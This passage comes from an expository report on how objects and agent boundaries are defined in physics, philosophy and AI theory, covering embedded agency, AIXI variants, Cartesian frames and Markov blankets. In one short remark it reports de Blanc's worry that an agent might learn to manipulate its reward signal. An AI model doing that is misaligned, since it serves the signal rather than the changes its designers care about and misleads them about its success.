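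They support the point with Quine's method of eliminating variables, but Turner's argument suggests that Quine's language still has individuals in the logician's sense. The inference about "larger than" needs placeholders, just as the one about the patches of oil did. Structural realists can give up things with identities of their own, but they haven't shown that anyone can reason about relations without positions for the relations to connect. As Konstantinou notes, they also refuse to say what makes a structure physical and not merely mathematical, so their world is hard to compare with one that contains things.

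### No preferred way to divide the universe

The physicist Chris Fields asks about objects at any scale, from electrons to laboratories. In *Decompositional equivalence* (2014), he defines the principle of that name as the claim that fundamental interactions stay the same however we divide a physical system into parts. For example, drawing an imaginary box around some of the water in a river doesn't change how the water flows.

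Total energy illustrates why physicists accept this. Suppose that parts A, B and C have energies of 5, 3 and 2 units on their own, the interaction between A and B has 1 unit, and the interaction between B and C has 6. The total is 17. If we call A and B together "the system", its energy is 9, C has 2, and the interaction across the boundary has 6. If we choose B and C instead, the system has 11, A has 5, and the interaction across the boundary has 1. The total is still 17, so the laws that depend on it are the same whichever boundary we choose.

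*Implementation of classical communication in a quantum world* (2012) treats the principle as an empirical assumption, and says evidence that energy isn't conserved, or doesn't add up in this way, would count against it. *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* (2011) compares denying the principle to believing that every boundary encloses some vital essence that acts unpredictably on everything outside.

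Fields combines the principle with Landauer's principle, that recording information requires an irreversible physical change and uses up energy. He argues that the two together imply standard quantum theory, a much stronger claim than this report needs. As part of that argument, he concludes that an observer always faces a black box, a system whose outward behaviour she can record but whose interior she can't see. She interacts with everything outside herself, and redrawing boundaries out there doesn't change what she records, so she can't tell from her records where the boundaries are. Fields's earlier paper, *Decompositional equivalence* (2010), adds that no finite experiment can demonstrate that two readings of an instrument refer to the same physical system.

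A technician who measures an amplifier on Monday and again on Tuesday can't prove that she measured the same amplifier twice. Reading its serial number both times doesn't prove it either, because that only gives her two more readings. Fields asks how she and a colleague can agree on which part of the world they mean by "the amplifier", and whether its cable belongs to it. He remarks that physicists had left this question to psychology. An observer must already have some way of picking out a system, whether innate or learned, and the laws of physics don't provide one.

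Fields's conclusion is convincing as a claim about proof, but less convincing as a claim about evidence. In the example with A, B and C, the laws apply equally to both boundaries, but there is far less interaction across the second, so someone who wants to predict the system while ignoring the rest would do better to choose B and C. Smith made the same point when he argued that objects are useful in a loosely connected world. The technician can also use a prior, as a BLOG program does, and conclude that there was probably one amplifier. Fields could answer that the technician's prior already divides the world into amplifiers and other things. Her inference would then have a justificatory presupposition, but it would presuppose only a prior that favours some divisions over others.

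### The instruments

All the evidence for quantum theory comes from instruments that physicists treat as lasting objects. For example, they calibrate a detector in the morning and rely on it in the afternoon. A theory that implies there are no lasting objects therefore seems to undermine its own evidence.

This objection has some force against someone who denies that detectors exist, but Ladyman and Ross don't deny this. A detector that is a real pattern can stay reliable from morning to afternoon, and quantum theory doesn't make large instruments unstable. The difficulty would be serious only if the evidence required a detector to have an identity of its own, and it is hard to see why it should. If someone replaced the detector at lunchtime with an exact duplicate, the afternoon's readings would be just as trustworthy. Physicists in different laboratories confirm one another's results with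 different detectors. They need instruments similar enough to respond in the same way, and Russell's postulate of quasi-permanence also relies on similarity.

A duplicate detector might be faulty, and checking it takes time. Physicists who believe the detector on the bench is the one from this morning can skip that check, so they have good practical reasons to think in terms of lasting instruments. They may also have to start this way, since nobody learned quantum theory before learning to handle equipment. But they can later revise what they think this belief amounts to, just as astronomers used sunrises to work out that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth.

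The evidence still includes some things that can be counted, such as experimental runs. Suppose a physicist repeats the two-box experiment 900 times to find out whether a pair of particles behave as bosons. She should find them sharing a box about 600 times if they do, and about 450 times if they are distinguishable, give or take about 15 in either case. To compare these figures with her results, she has to know that the results come from 900 separate runs and that none was recorded twice. She therefore has to tell the runs apart, even though she doesn't need to tell the particles apart within any run.

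## Agents that are part of the world they model, 2008 to 2025

The physicist who counts her 900 runs is made of the same kinds of particle as those in her boxes. A complete description of the laboratory would include her, her notebook and her beliefs about bosons. AIXI avoids this complication because a fixed boundary separates it from its environment. Since 2008 several researchers have tried to describe agents without assuming such a boundary. They all have to say what counts as the agent, but some of them assume surprisingly little in doing so.

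### An agent as two functions

David Wolpert proposed one of the most minimal definitions in 2008. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) reviews and extends it. The definition starts with a set U of possible histories of the whole universe. An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. For each history, X gives the device's setup, including the question to be answered, and Y gives the device's yes-or-no answer.

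Anything else about the world, such as the weather at noon, is also a function Γ on U. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup x such that it correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

Under Wolpert's definition, a device that infers whether the sun is shining must be able to answer both "Is it light?" and "Is it dark?". Wolpert complains that some formal theories of knowledge count a rock on the Moon as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the light. His definition excludes the rock if we treat being warm as a "yes", because the rock has no setup in which it is warm when it is dark.

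In other respects the definition is generous. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories:

| History | Setup | Answer | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?". Setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?", but only because Setup 2 never occurs in a history where Γ is 2. This counts as a success for the device even if it is an accident.

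Even by this generous standard, no device can infer its own answer. If we ask a device "Will you answer no?", both answers are wrong. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other, so that somebody could choose their questions independently. He proved that two distinguishable devices can't each infer the other's answer. To see why, suppose that two clerks, Mia and Tom, each write yes or no on a slip of paper.

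1. If Mia can infer Tom's answer, she has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does Tom write yes?". With that setup, her slip always matches his.
2. If Tom can infer Mia's answer, he has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does Mia write no?". With that setup, his slip is always the opposite of hers.
3. Because the clerks are distinguishable, there is a history in which both have these setups.
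4. In that history their slips would both match and differ, which is impossible.

The proof holds however fast the clerks can calculate, whatever the laws of physics are and whoever writes first, but it requires independent questions. Suppose a single switch sets both clerks to ask whether the other writes yes, or both to ask whether the other writes no. They can then both be right every time, by writing the same answer in the first case and opposite answers in the second. Wolpert says that devices which aren't distinguishable aren't fully separate, and no device is distinguishable from itself. His test therefore partly determines what counts as a separate device, without mentioning bodies or boundaries.

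The theory presupposes individuals in the logician's sense, since it needs distinct histories and a criterion for when two of them involve the same setup. But X and Y don't have to describe the same thing. X could be the position of a switch in Oslo and Y the colour of a lamp in Lima, and the theorems would still hold. In Wolpert's example of observation, a person connects the two. Wolpert restricts U to histories in which she is alive and of sound mind from the time she considers the question until she answers it. The proofs don't need this lasting person, but without her, or something like her, it is hard to see why we should call the pair an agent.

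### Taking away AIXI's boundary

Wolpert's definition doesn't explain how an agent could learn that it is part of a world. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks how an agent could use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains the agent and carries out its computations. Researchers call this problem naturalized induction.

Suppose the ball on the robot's track is made of ice, and the robot's processor warms the room. The longer the robot calculates where the ball will go, the more of the ball melts. AIXI's hypotheses take only its actions as input, and calculating isn't one of those actions, so none of the hypotheses can represent AIXI's thinking as the cause of the melting.

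In a comment on So8res's post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), a reader asked why an agent couldn't learn such facts from its observations, for example with sensors that detect the heat of its own hardware. This would help somewhat, since the robot could learn that ice tends to melt after a difficult shot and avoid such shots. But it still couldn't decide to think less about a shot unless its designer had made that one of its actions.

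*Embedded Agency* describes a proposal that an agent should keep its introspective knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe, and connect the two with a bridging hypothesis. For instance, a robot might suppose that it sees pixel 9 light up whenever a certain wire carries a current. To state this, the robot has to single out a wire in its model of the universe, but it doesn't have to say where the robot itself ends. *Embedded Agency* questions whether this is the right structure, and remarks that we don't imagine babies learning this way.

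Choosing an action is harder without a boundary. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and knows its own program. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take five, I get x dollars, and if I take ten, I get y." If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it takes the five:

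1. Let P be the statement "If I take five, I get five, and if I take ten, I get nothing."
2. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. It would then be false that the agent takes ten. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so P would be true.
3. The agent's own logic can prove step 2, that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement for which logic can prove this has a proof.
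5. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

An agent outside its environment would avoid this because it treats the result as a function of its action, and can replace "five" with "ten" without asking whether it could really choose ten. *Embedded Agency* says that once we can consider putting a different agent into the problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and the rest, "which is most of the work". But to make this division, the agent only has to treat its action as a place that something else could have filled, much as Frege's thought about the ball has a place for whatever is red, and doesn't have to think of itself as a body.

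In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their agent, which they call joint AIXI, uses a single universal prior for the whole sequence of actions and perceptions, so that the same program can explain both. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but had not proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to show that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each perception repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next perception will match the action. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem. However, no program can produce such a sequence, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence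 itself.

Rescaling Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol, to make up for programs that stop printing, partly repairs the problem. Joint AIXI then learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are. This suggests that in the copying environment it was assigning some probability to no further perceptions at all, rather than predicting the wrong one. Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

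A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Wyeth and Hutter model its prior by multiplying a weight for the policy by a weight for the environment, which treats the two as independent. If the world contains a second robot that runs the same 500-bit program as the agent, Self-AIXI's prior counts those bits twice, once for the agent and once for the world. Joint AIXI's prior can count them once and use the program in both places, so it may give such a world roughly 2^500 times as much weight. A prior can therefore presuppose that agent and world are separate even if none of its hypotheses includes that assumption. Joint AIXI doesn't make this assumption, but it still has to distinguish actions from the other symbols in the sequence.

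AIXI also has trouble reasoning about other agents as capable as itself. Its hypotheses cover only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI isn't computable even in this sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider any environment containing another AIXI. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed solving this problem by giving agents and environments access to the same "reflective oracle". This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox. An agent can then reason about other agents in the same way as it reasons about everything else. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still requires unlimited computing power.

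### Code that the world runs

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) departs further from AIXI. It first lets the environment read and change the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, and the environment determines which program it gets. In the paper's final model, the environment also runs the agent's program, so the agent is just part of the environment's memory.

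If π stands for the contents of that part of memory, the value of a history up to step t is

V(history) = the sum over all π of ρ(π | history) × [γ × u(history, π) + V(history, π)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment will produce the contents π next, u is the utility of the result, and γ is the weight given to utility at step t. The formula has no terms for actions or perceptions. The best agent is the initial contents, up to some maximum length, that lead to the highest value.

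Orseau and Ring suggest picturing this in the Game of Life. The agent might start as a square of 10 by 10 cells, which has 2^100 possible patterns. In their example, utility is 1 as long as part of the agent keeps a particular pattern, its "heart", and 0 otherwise. If the heart is a block of four cells, a glider can destroy it, as in the collision that left every cell off. A better starting pattern might include an eater in the glider's path.

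The agent has a definite boundary only at the start, and Orseau and Ring note that this boundary may blur or disappear as soon as the agent and its surroundings interact. After that, π is only a "window" onto the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, and the window could grow to cover the whole grid. If the window stays on the original cells, an agent that drifts away like a glider gets no utility, even if its heart is intact. If the window covers the grid and the utility function counts a heart anywhere, a copy is as good as the original. Their formalism therefore requires somebody to individuate the agent once, but not to reidentify it later.

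They also ask which part of this arrangement is the agent, and mention the initial program, the utility function and the weights γ as candidates. On their account, only the programmers who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, although they too are part of the environment. *Embedded Agency* objects that the definition relies on something like a superintelligent designer who decides from outside the universe what to put into it. This in effect replaces the boundary around the agent with one around its designer. Wyeth and Hutter object instead that the model makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

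### Goals about things that a better theory drops

An agent's goals can presuppose objects even if its predictions don't. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms aren't clearly defined, its predictions may improve, but its goal may no longer determine which outcomes to prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

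AIXI avoids such crises because it only tries to increase the numbers it receives as rewards. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent might learn to manipulate the reward that merely signals them. He proposes translating the old goal into the new theory instead.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searches for a translation from the new squares to the old ones and another in the opposite direction. With a good pair of translations, either model can be used in place of the other. For example, if we translate a new square into an old one, move left in the old model and translate back, we should end up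 where moving left in the new model would have taken us.

The best of ten runs matched the end squares with the old end squares, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle square with the old second and third squares, with a probability of about a half each. The agent's goal therefore still favours only the right-hand end. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

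A goal that depends on the identity of particles fares worse. Suppose an agent thinks particles 1 and 2 have distinct identities and wants particle 1 to be in the left-hand box. It then adopts a theory that says only how many particles are in each box. De Blanc requires the translation between the theories to depend on their structure, not their labels. If nothing the agent can do or see distinguishes the particles, "one in each box" should translate into "particle 1 on the left" and "particle 2 on the left" with equal probability. The values are then 1 for two particles on the left, 0.5 for one and 0 for none, so the agent that cared about a particular particle now wants as many particles as possible on the left.

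This may or may not be a reasonable successor to the original goal. The child who wants her own ball back would hardly count a ball as half as good because it has an even chance of being hers under one arbitrary labelling. Her goal presupposes reidentification in the logical sense, because we can't state the goal without saying that the ball she gets is the ball she lost.

De Blanc's method also keeps AIXI's boundary between agent and environment. He treats the agent's possible sensations and movements as fixed by its body, and uses them to compare the two theories. The right-hand end of the new corridor is easy to find partly because it looks the same as before. An agent whose sensors changed along with its theory would have less basis for comparison, and de Blanc leaves that case to others.

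*Embedded Agency* suggests that people avoid many such crises because what they value exists only in high-level models. Someone who loves her dog doesn't have to reconsider what she values when physicists revise their theory of electrons. She therefore has a reason to keep thinking about dogs even if she could predict everything from electrons.

### One set of worlds, two agents

Scott Garrabrant proposed Cartesian frames in 2020 as a way to describe agents without treating the division between agent and environment as a basic feature of the world. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a rule that determines which possible world results from each combination. If the sets are finite, we can write the frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns.

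Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses an example with four worlds: umbrella and rain (UR), umbrella and sun (US), no umbrella and rain (NR), and no umbrella and sun (NS). The obvious table is:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | UR | US |
| Don't carry one | NR | NS |

But we can arrange the same four worlds differently:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Do what suits the weather | UR | NS |
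| Do the opposite | NR | US |

An agent controls whether something happens if one of its rows guarantees it and another rules it out. In the first table, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. In the second, it instead controls whether its action suits the weather, and the agent's side of the division now includes whatever reads the sky and moves the arm accordingly. Turning the first table on its side would make the weather the agent. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) includes a powerless bystander, with one row and four columns, and an agent with complete control, with four rows and one column. An agent that can see the weather before it acts has all four rows from the two tables, and Garrabrant says we can take the pair from either table as its basic options.

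Frames also yield a distinction between perceiving and acting, which AIXI's designer has to supply. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes whether something is the case if it can always make its choice depend on whether it is. That is, for any two rows, the agent must have a row with the same worlds as the first wherever the thing is the case and the same worlds as the second wherever it isn't. It follows that an agent can't observe what it controls. If it could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella, it would have a row for "If I am carrying an umbrella, don't carry one, and if I'm not, carry one." Every world in that row would have to be one where the agent carries an umbrella exactly if it doesn't, which is impossible. Wolpert's question "Will you answer no?" leads to the same kind of contradiction.

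*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* doesn't assume that an agent is an object that persists over time. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) show how the theory can replace persistence with a relation between tables whose rows are an agent's options. A woman who has promised to carry an umbrella has only the row for carrying it left, and they treat her as a "subagent" of the woman who hadn't yet promised. They use the same relation for a company and its sales department, so one concept covers an agent's parts and its later stages.

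The theory distinguishes actions by their results, so two rows that contain the same world in every column are in effect a single option. Wearing red socks and wearing yellow socks are two options if the worlds include sock colour, and one if they don't. So the number of options depends on how finely we describe the worlds, much like the number of things in Frege's pile of cards.

A frame presupposes a set of distinct worlds and an agent that can freely choose between the rows of its table. If the laws of nature and the initial state allow only one history, somebody still has to decide which other histories to include in the table. The theory shows how little we need to describe something as an agent, but it gives no way to identify which tables describe real agents. It treats weather that "chooses" rain the same way as a person who chooses an umbrella.

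### Whether the boundary is only in the description

Some people who discuss these problems online conclude that the separation between an agent and its environment exists only in our description. Their opponents reply that this argument would eliminate every difference between things. Regardless of how we describe them, the atoms in a chair are bound to one another much more strongly than to the floor, and far more information flows within a person's brain than between two people exchanging comments.

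Defenders of the first view answer that anyone who mentions these differences is already using a model, and that we can't check what separations there would be without one. This is true, but it applies to every claim. Stating a mountain's height requires a unit, yet the mountain doesn't get taller when we switch from metres to feet. Likewise, in the example with parts A, B and C, we can choose the boundary, but not how much interaction crosses the one we choose.

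The reply shows that some things are more strongly connected than others, but not that these differences single out one boundary. A chair's leg holds together more firmly than the joint that connects it to the seat, so if we went by the strength of bonds, we might count a chair as five things. We might instead measure information flow, and find that the robot's arm belongs with its processor but the ball doesn't. If a technician disconnects the arm's sensors, the flow drops, and we have to decide how much flow is enough. Researchers who use Markov blankets, sets of variables that screen off what is inside from what is outside, must also choose which variables to use and how complete the screening must be.

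The boundary of an agent is partly a choice, though some choices give better predictions than others. The agent does not need to know its own boundary before it starts to learn, because it can estimate from data how strongly things are connected.

### Finding oneself in the world

An agent that has a model of the world may still need to know where in the model it is. Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) answers this in terms of computations. The agent has beliefs about physics and about what various programs would output, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform works out which computations a physical history contains. Roughly, a history contains a computation if it would have been different had the computation's result been different. A calculator that shows 42 after somebody enters 6 × 7 passes this test, because its display depends on the product. A house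 with the number 42 painted on its door doesn't. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to Kosoy's use of sets of probability distributions in place of a single one, with each policy judged by its worst case.)

On this account, an agent exists in a history if the history contains the agent's program running with the observations the agent has made. The agent doesn't need a particular body or location. If a technician replaces a robot's processor, the agent still exists as long as the new processor runs the same program with the same memories. The theory records which computations occur but not how often, so two robots with the same program and the same observations count as one agent. It therefore presupposes that we can tell programs and sequences of observations apart, but not that we can tell machines apart.

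An agent may not even need a notion of itself. "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was making the mess himself. He had believed all along that some shopper had a torn bag, but he stopped to fix it only when he came to believe "I have a torn bag". No description of the shop without indexicals would have been enough to make him stop.

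A very simple system can act on "here" without having a concept of it. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a test world of memory slots arranged in a circle. Programs in these slots refer to other slots by relative distance, so a program can't know the number of its own slot. If copies of a program in slots 100 and 600 both carry out an instruction to change the slot five ahead, one changes slot 105 and the other changes slot 605, and neither needs to represent itself, as an object or otherwise.

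This changes if the program also has a map that uses slot numbers and shows that slot 600 is about to be erased. The program then has to determine whether slot 600 is "here". If its only evidence is that there are copies at slots 100 and 600, it might give each location a probability of 1/2. If the map also shows a 7 in the slot before 100 and a 9 in the slot before 600, the program can settle the question by reading the slot before its own. It then has a map with one place marked "here". That place is an individual in the logician's sense, but it doesn't need an outline and doesn't have to last.

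A robot that charges its battery tonight in order to work tomorrow has to predict that whatever starts up in the morning will carry on with the work. Although its plan seems to assume that it will still exist tomorrow, it doesn't have to judge that this will be the same robot, unless its goal is to survive. *Embedded Agency* argues that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of the environment, and that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same.

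Copies of an agent raise a harder problem, because the way an agent draws its boundary can change what it ought to do. Suppose two robots with the same program and the same experiences each decide whether to share a charger or seize it. If both share, each gets three hours of power. If both seize it, they damage the socket and get one hour each. If only one seizes it, that robot gets four hours and the other gets none. A robot that identifies with only one machine will seize the charger, because this gains it an hour whatever the other machine does. A robot that identifies with the program running in both machines will share, because it is choosing between three hours for each machine and one hour for each. *Embedded Agency* notes that whether you think you control both copies depends on how you draw the boundary around yourself.

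The robots have to work out whether they are making two decisions or one. An indexical doesn't help, since both robots can say "I" correctly and still disagree with a third about what "I" controls. Establishing that there are two bodies, which nobody doubts, doesn't help either.

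## Deriving objects from the statistics of the world, 2013 to 2026

An agent that starts without a boundary can estimate how strongly variables are connected, but it still needs a rule for turning degrees of connection into separate things. Two research programmes have looked for such a rule in statistics. In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that a thing is whatever has a Markov blanket screening it off from everything else. Since 2020 the researcher John Wentworth has asked how much of what happens inside a thing affects variables far away. Both start with variables, such as the temperatures of rooms or the positions of molecules, and try to derive objects from them.

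### Friston's definition of a thing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as an aid to calculation. If z stands for some of the variables in a model, b for their blanket and s for all the rest, then

p(z, s | b) = p(z | b) × p(s | b)

In words, once we know b, learning s doesn't improve our estimate of z.

Friston applied this idea to physical systems that change over time. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) describes his 2013 version, in which the variables fall into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. External and internal variables influence each other only through the sensory and active ones, which together form the blanket. In a cell, the blanket would be something like the membrane. As part of a wider theory called the free energy principle, Friston also argued that the internal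 variables of such a system behave as if they were inferring what is going on outside it.

Working within this theory, Beck and Ramstead say in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) that anything we can sensibly call a thing must have a boundary with its environment, and that a Markov blanket is such a boundary. The definition doesn't mention matter, surfaces or solidity. It would suit an embedded agent, which could look for its own boundary the same way it looks for a cat's.

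### Three rooms and two sets of variables

Suppose three rooms stand in a row, and the amounts by which each is warmer or cooler than usual, x1, x2 and x3, follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose its precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances, has rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). We can find blankets from this matrix with a rule that Biehl and colleagues use, which is that a zero means two variables are independent once we know all the others.

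The zero is the entry for x1 and x3. Warmth spreads along the row, so they have a correlation of 1/3, but the correlation disappears once we know x2. Our best estimate of x3 is then half of x2, whatever x1 is. So the middle room, x2, is a Markov blanket for the first, x1.

Now suppose the meters record x1, x2 and the total y3 = x1 + x3. They give us the same information as before, since we can recover x3 by subtraction. But the blanket changes:

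1. The probability of any three temperatures depends on 2x1² + 2x2² + 2x3² − 2x1x2 − 2x2x3.
2. If we replace x3 with y3 − x1, this becomes 4x1² + 2x2² + 2y3² − 4x1y3 − 2x2y3.
3. The term with x1x2 has cancelled out, and the rows of the new matrix are (4, 0, −2), (0, 2, −1) and (−2, −1, 2).

The zero is now for the pair x1 and x2, so y3 separates the first room from the middle one. The middle room is connected in the same way to both neighbours, so once we know their total, the middle room's temperature doesn't help us work out how much of that total comes from each.

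The rooms are the same in both descriptions. Somebody who grew up with y3 would have to define x3 as a difference, just as somebody who grew up with "grue" would need a more complicated definition of "green", so we can't call y3 artificial just because it adds up two rooms that don't touch. We prefer x1, x2 and x3 because each belongs to one place and neighbouring places affect each other most. That assumption about nearness is like the one in Russell's postulate of quasi-permanence, and it isn't part of the definition of a blanket.

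### Two definitions of a blanket

Biehl and colleagues found a different problem when they proved that neither of two definitions of a blanket implies the other. Friston's 2013 definition is based on which variables influence which. Later papers define a blanket by probabilities, requiring the internal and external variables to be independent once we know the blanket's present state.

The rooms illustrate half of this result. Suppose the middle room's temperature depends only on the weather, and the outer rooms slowly warm or cool towards the middle room's temperature. The outer rooms never influence each other directly, so the first definition holds. But if a heatwave ended an hour ago, both outer rooms may still be warm although the middle one has cooled. Knowing the middle room's present temperature therefore doesn't make the outer rooms' temperatures independent, so the second definition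 fails. We would need to know the middle room's whole temperature history.

Biehl and colleagues also criticised Friston's argument that anything with a blanket seems to make inferences. Friston treated the internal variables as encoding a belief about the external variables, in the form of a probability distribution, and tried to show that this belief matches the actual probabilities. Part of his argument relied on the mismatch between the two staying the same when the internal and active variables change. But a mismatch can stay the same without being zero, as with a clock that is always ten minutes slow. Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to an earlier step, the claim that a suitable distribution always exists. They showed that, under the assumptions of one later paper, sensory variables can't directly influence internal ones, so it is doubtful whether they should be called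 "sensory". They didn't conclude that the general idea was hopeless, and their results don't affect theories that assume an agent of the kind Friston described.

Friston's group responded to the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). Beck and Ramstead use a newer version of the theory, in which a blanket separates whole histories. They accept that a system with such a blanket usually won't also have one in its present state. The newer version gives the right answer about the rooms after the heatwave, but it doesn't remove the dependence on variables. In the original row of rooms, if the two outer rooms behave alike, the history of y3 separates the history of x1 from that of x2.

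### Boundaries in the model and boundaries in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that Friston's followers have confused a feature of their models with a feature of the world. Suppose a shopper thinks that last month's weather affects how ripe a watermelon is, and that its ripeness affects how it sounds when knocked. In her model, ripeness is a Markov blanket between the weather and the sound. But ripeness isn't a physical boundary between them, and a botanist with a more detailed model might have a different blanket.

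Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket of this sort a Pearl blanket. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the edge of an organism. Researchers have used Friston blankets to argue about where minds and living things end, and even to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as something like an organism. Bruineberg and colleagues think these researchers must either keep to Pearl blankets, which are useful but don't settle such questions, or add assumptions about what the world is like. If they add assumptions, those assumptions support the conclusions, not the mathematics. In the three-room example, they would have to assume that x3 is a real quantity of the right kind and y3 isn't.

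The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but think there is a continuum between the two readings. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues, claiming that Friston blankets can't do what their supporters want even if we allow them. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle doesn't identify the variables we need to understand a brain at either a high or a low level.

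Spector and Graham's objection is the most important one here. Even on the most realistic reading of Markov blankets, a reasoner can't use them to find objects until it has some variables, and the objects it finds depend on which variables it has.

### Blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead accept much of this. They write that a blanket only indicates one possible way of dividing a system in two. Every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, so blankets alone hardly narrow down the possible divisions. Fields would say that the laws of physics don't favour any of these divisions either.

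Friston's followers had often added the condition that a thing and its blanket must always consist of the same elements. Beck and Ramstead think this wrongly rules out a flame moving along a fuse, because the flame keeps burning new material, and wrongly counts any stretch of the fuse as a thing. They instead choose the blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

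Their program receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. It then does the following:

1. It labels each element at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it. An element can't go from inside to outside without being on the boundary first.
2. It gives the inside, the boundary and the outside a few summary variables each. The inside and the outside can affect each other only through the boundary.
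3. It adjusts the labels and the summary variables in turn until they settle, and scores the result by how well it fits the data and how simple it is.

A complete search would be impossible, because 200 points on a fuse can be assigned the three labels in more than 10^95 ways at a single moment. Beck and Ramstead therefore ran the program at least ten times on each problem and kept the result with the best score.

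They tested the new program on four simulated systems. In the first, five balls hang in a row, and when the ball at one end hits the others, the ball at the far end swings out. An older method, which uses fixed blankets, always picked out the middle ball. The new program most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object, so the object is on the left at one moment and on the right soon afterwards, although no ball has crossed over. A person may also see a single pendulum there, even though this object isn't a body.

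In the best-scoring results for the burning fuse, the program labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. In some other runs, it picked out the burnt part of the fuse instead. The third system was a single point that circles in one region for a while and then moves to another. The program labelled the point as the object in one region and as the environment in the other.

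In the last test, a disordered collection of particles formed something like a cell. The program could label up to eleven objects and used five labels: the initial disorder, an early membrane, a later membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It treated the loose and tight nuclei as different objects, though a person watching the simulation might say that one nucleus had tightened. The program assigns labels by behavior, so a thing gets a new label when it starts to behave differently.

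This fits Beck and Ramstead's theory, which is mainly about types of object. Two objects belong to the same type if their boundaries behave the same way statistically. The assistant's duplicate ball and the original would pass that test, so the test can't show which one came out from behind the screen.

The program finds flames and membranes that nobody described to it, and it doesn't presuppose bodies. But it needs elements that it can tell apart and follow. The third ball in one frame must be the third ball in the next, and the designers number the balls before the program starts. They also set the maximum number of objects and the number of summary variables for each. Beck and Ramstead don't claim that the program's objects have any special metaphysical status. They say that good labels help with prediction and data compression, which supports only the practical sense of "presuppose".

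### Pointing to a flower

Wentworth started with the problem of reidentifying an object over time. In *Pointing to a Flower*, a 2020 post, he imagines a simulation of a garden that includes every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. A program must then track the flower so that, at any later time, it can list the flower's particles or produce a picture of the flower without the background. Wentworth considers several simple rules for doing this and, for each rule, describes a case in which it fails.

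| The flower is... | When the rule fails |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at the start | the flower gradually replaces most of its molecules |
| whatever is in that region later | the flower moves |
| whatever looks the same later | it blooms or wilts, or another flower looks just like it |
| an instance of a recurring pattern | there are no other flowers |
| a connected region of dense matter | somebody dunks it in a bucket of water |
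| the cells with its DNA, and whatever is very close to them | a technique for enlarging specimens bursts the cells |

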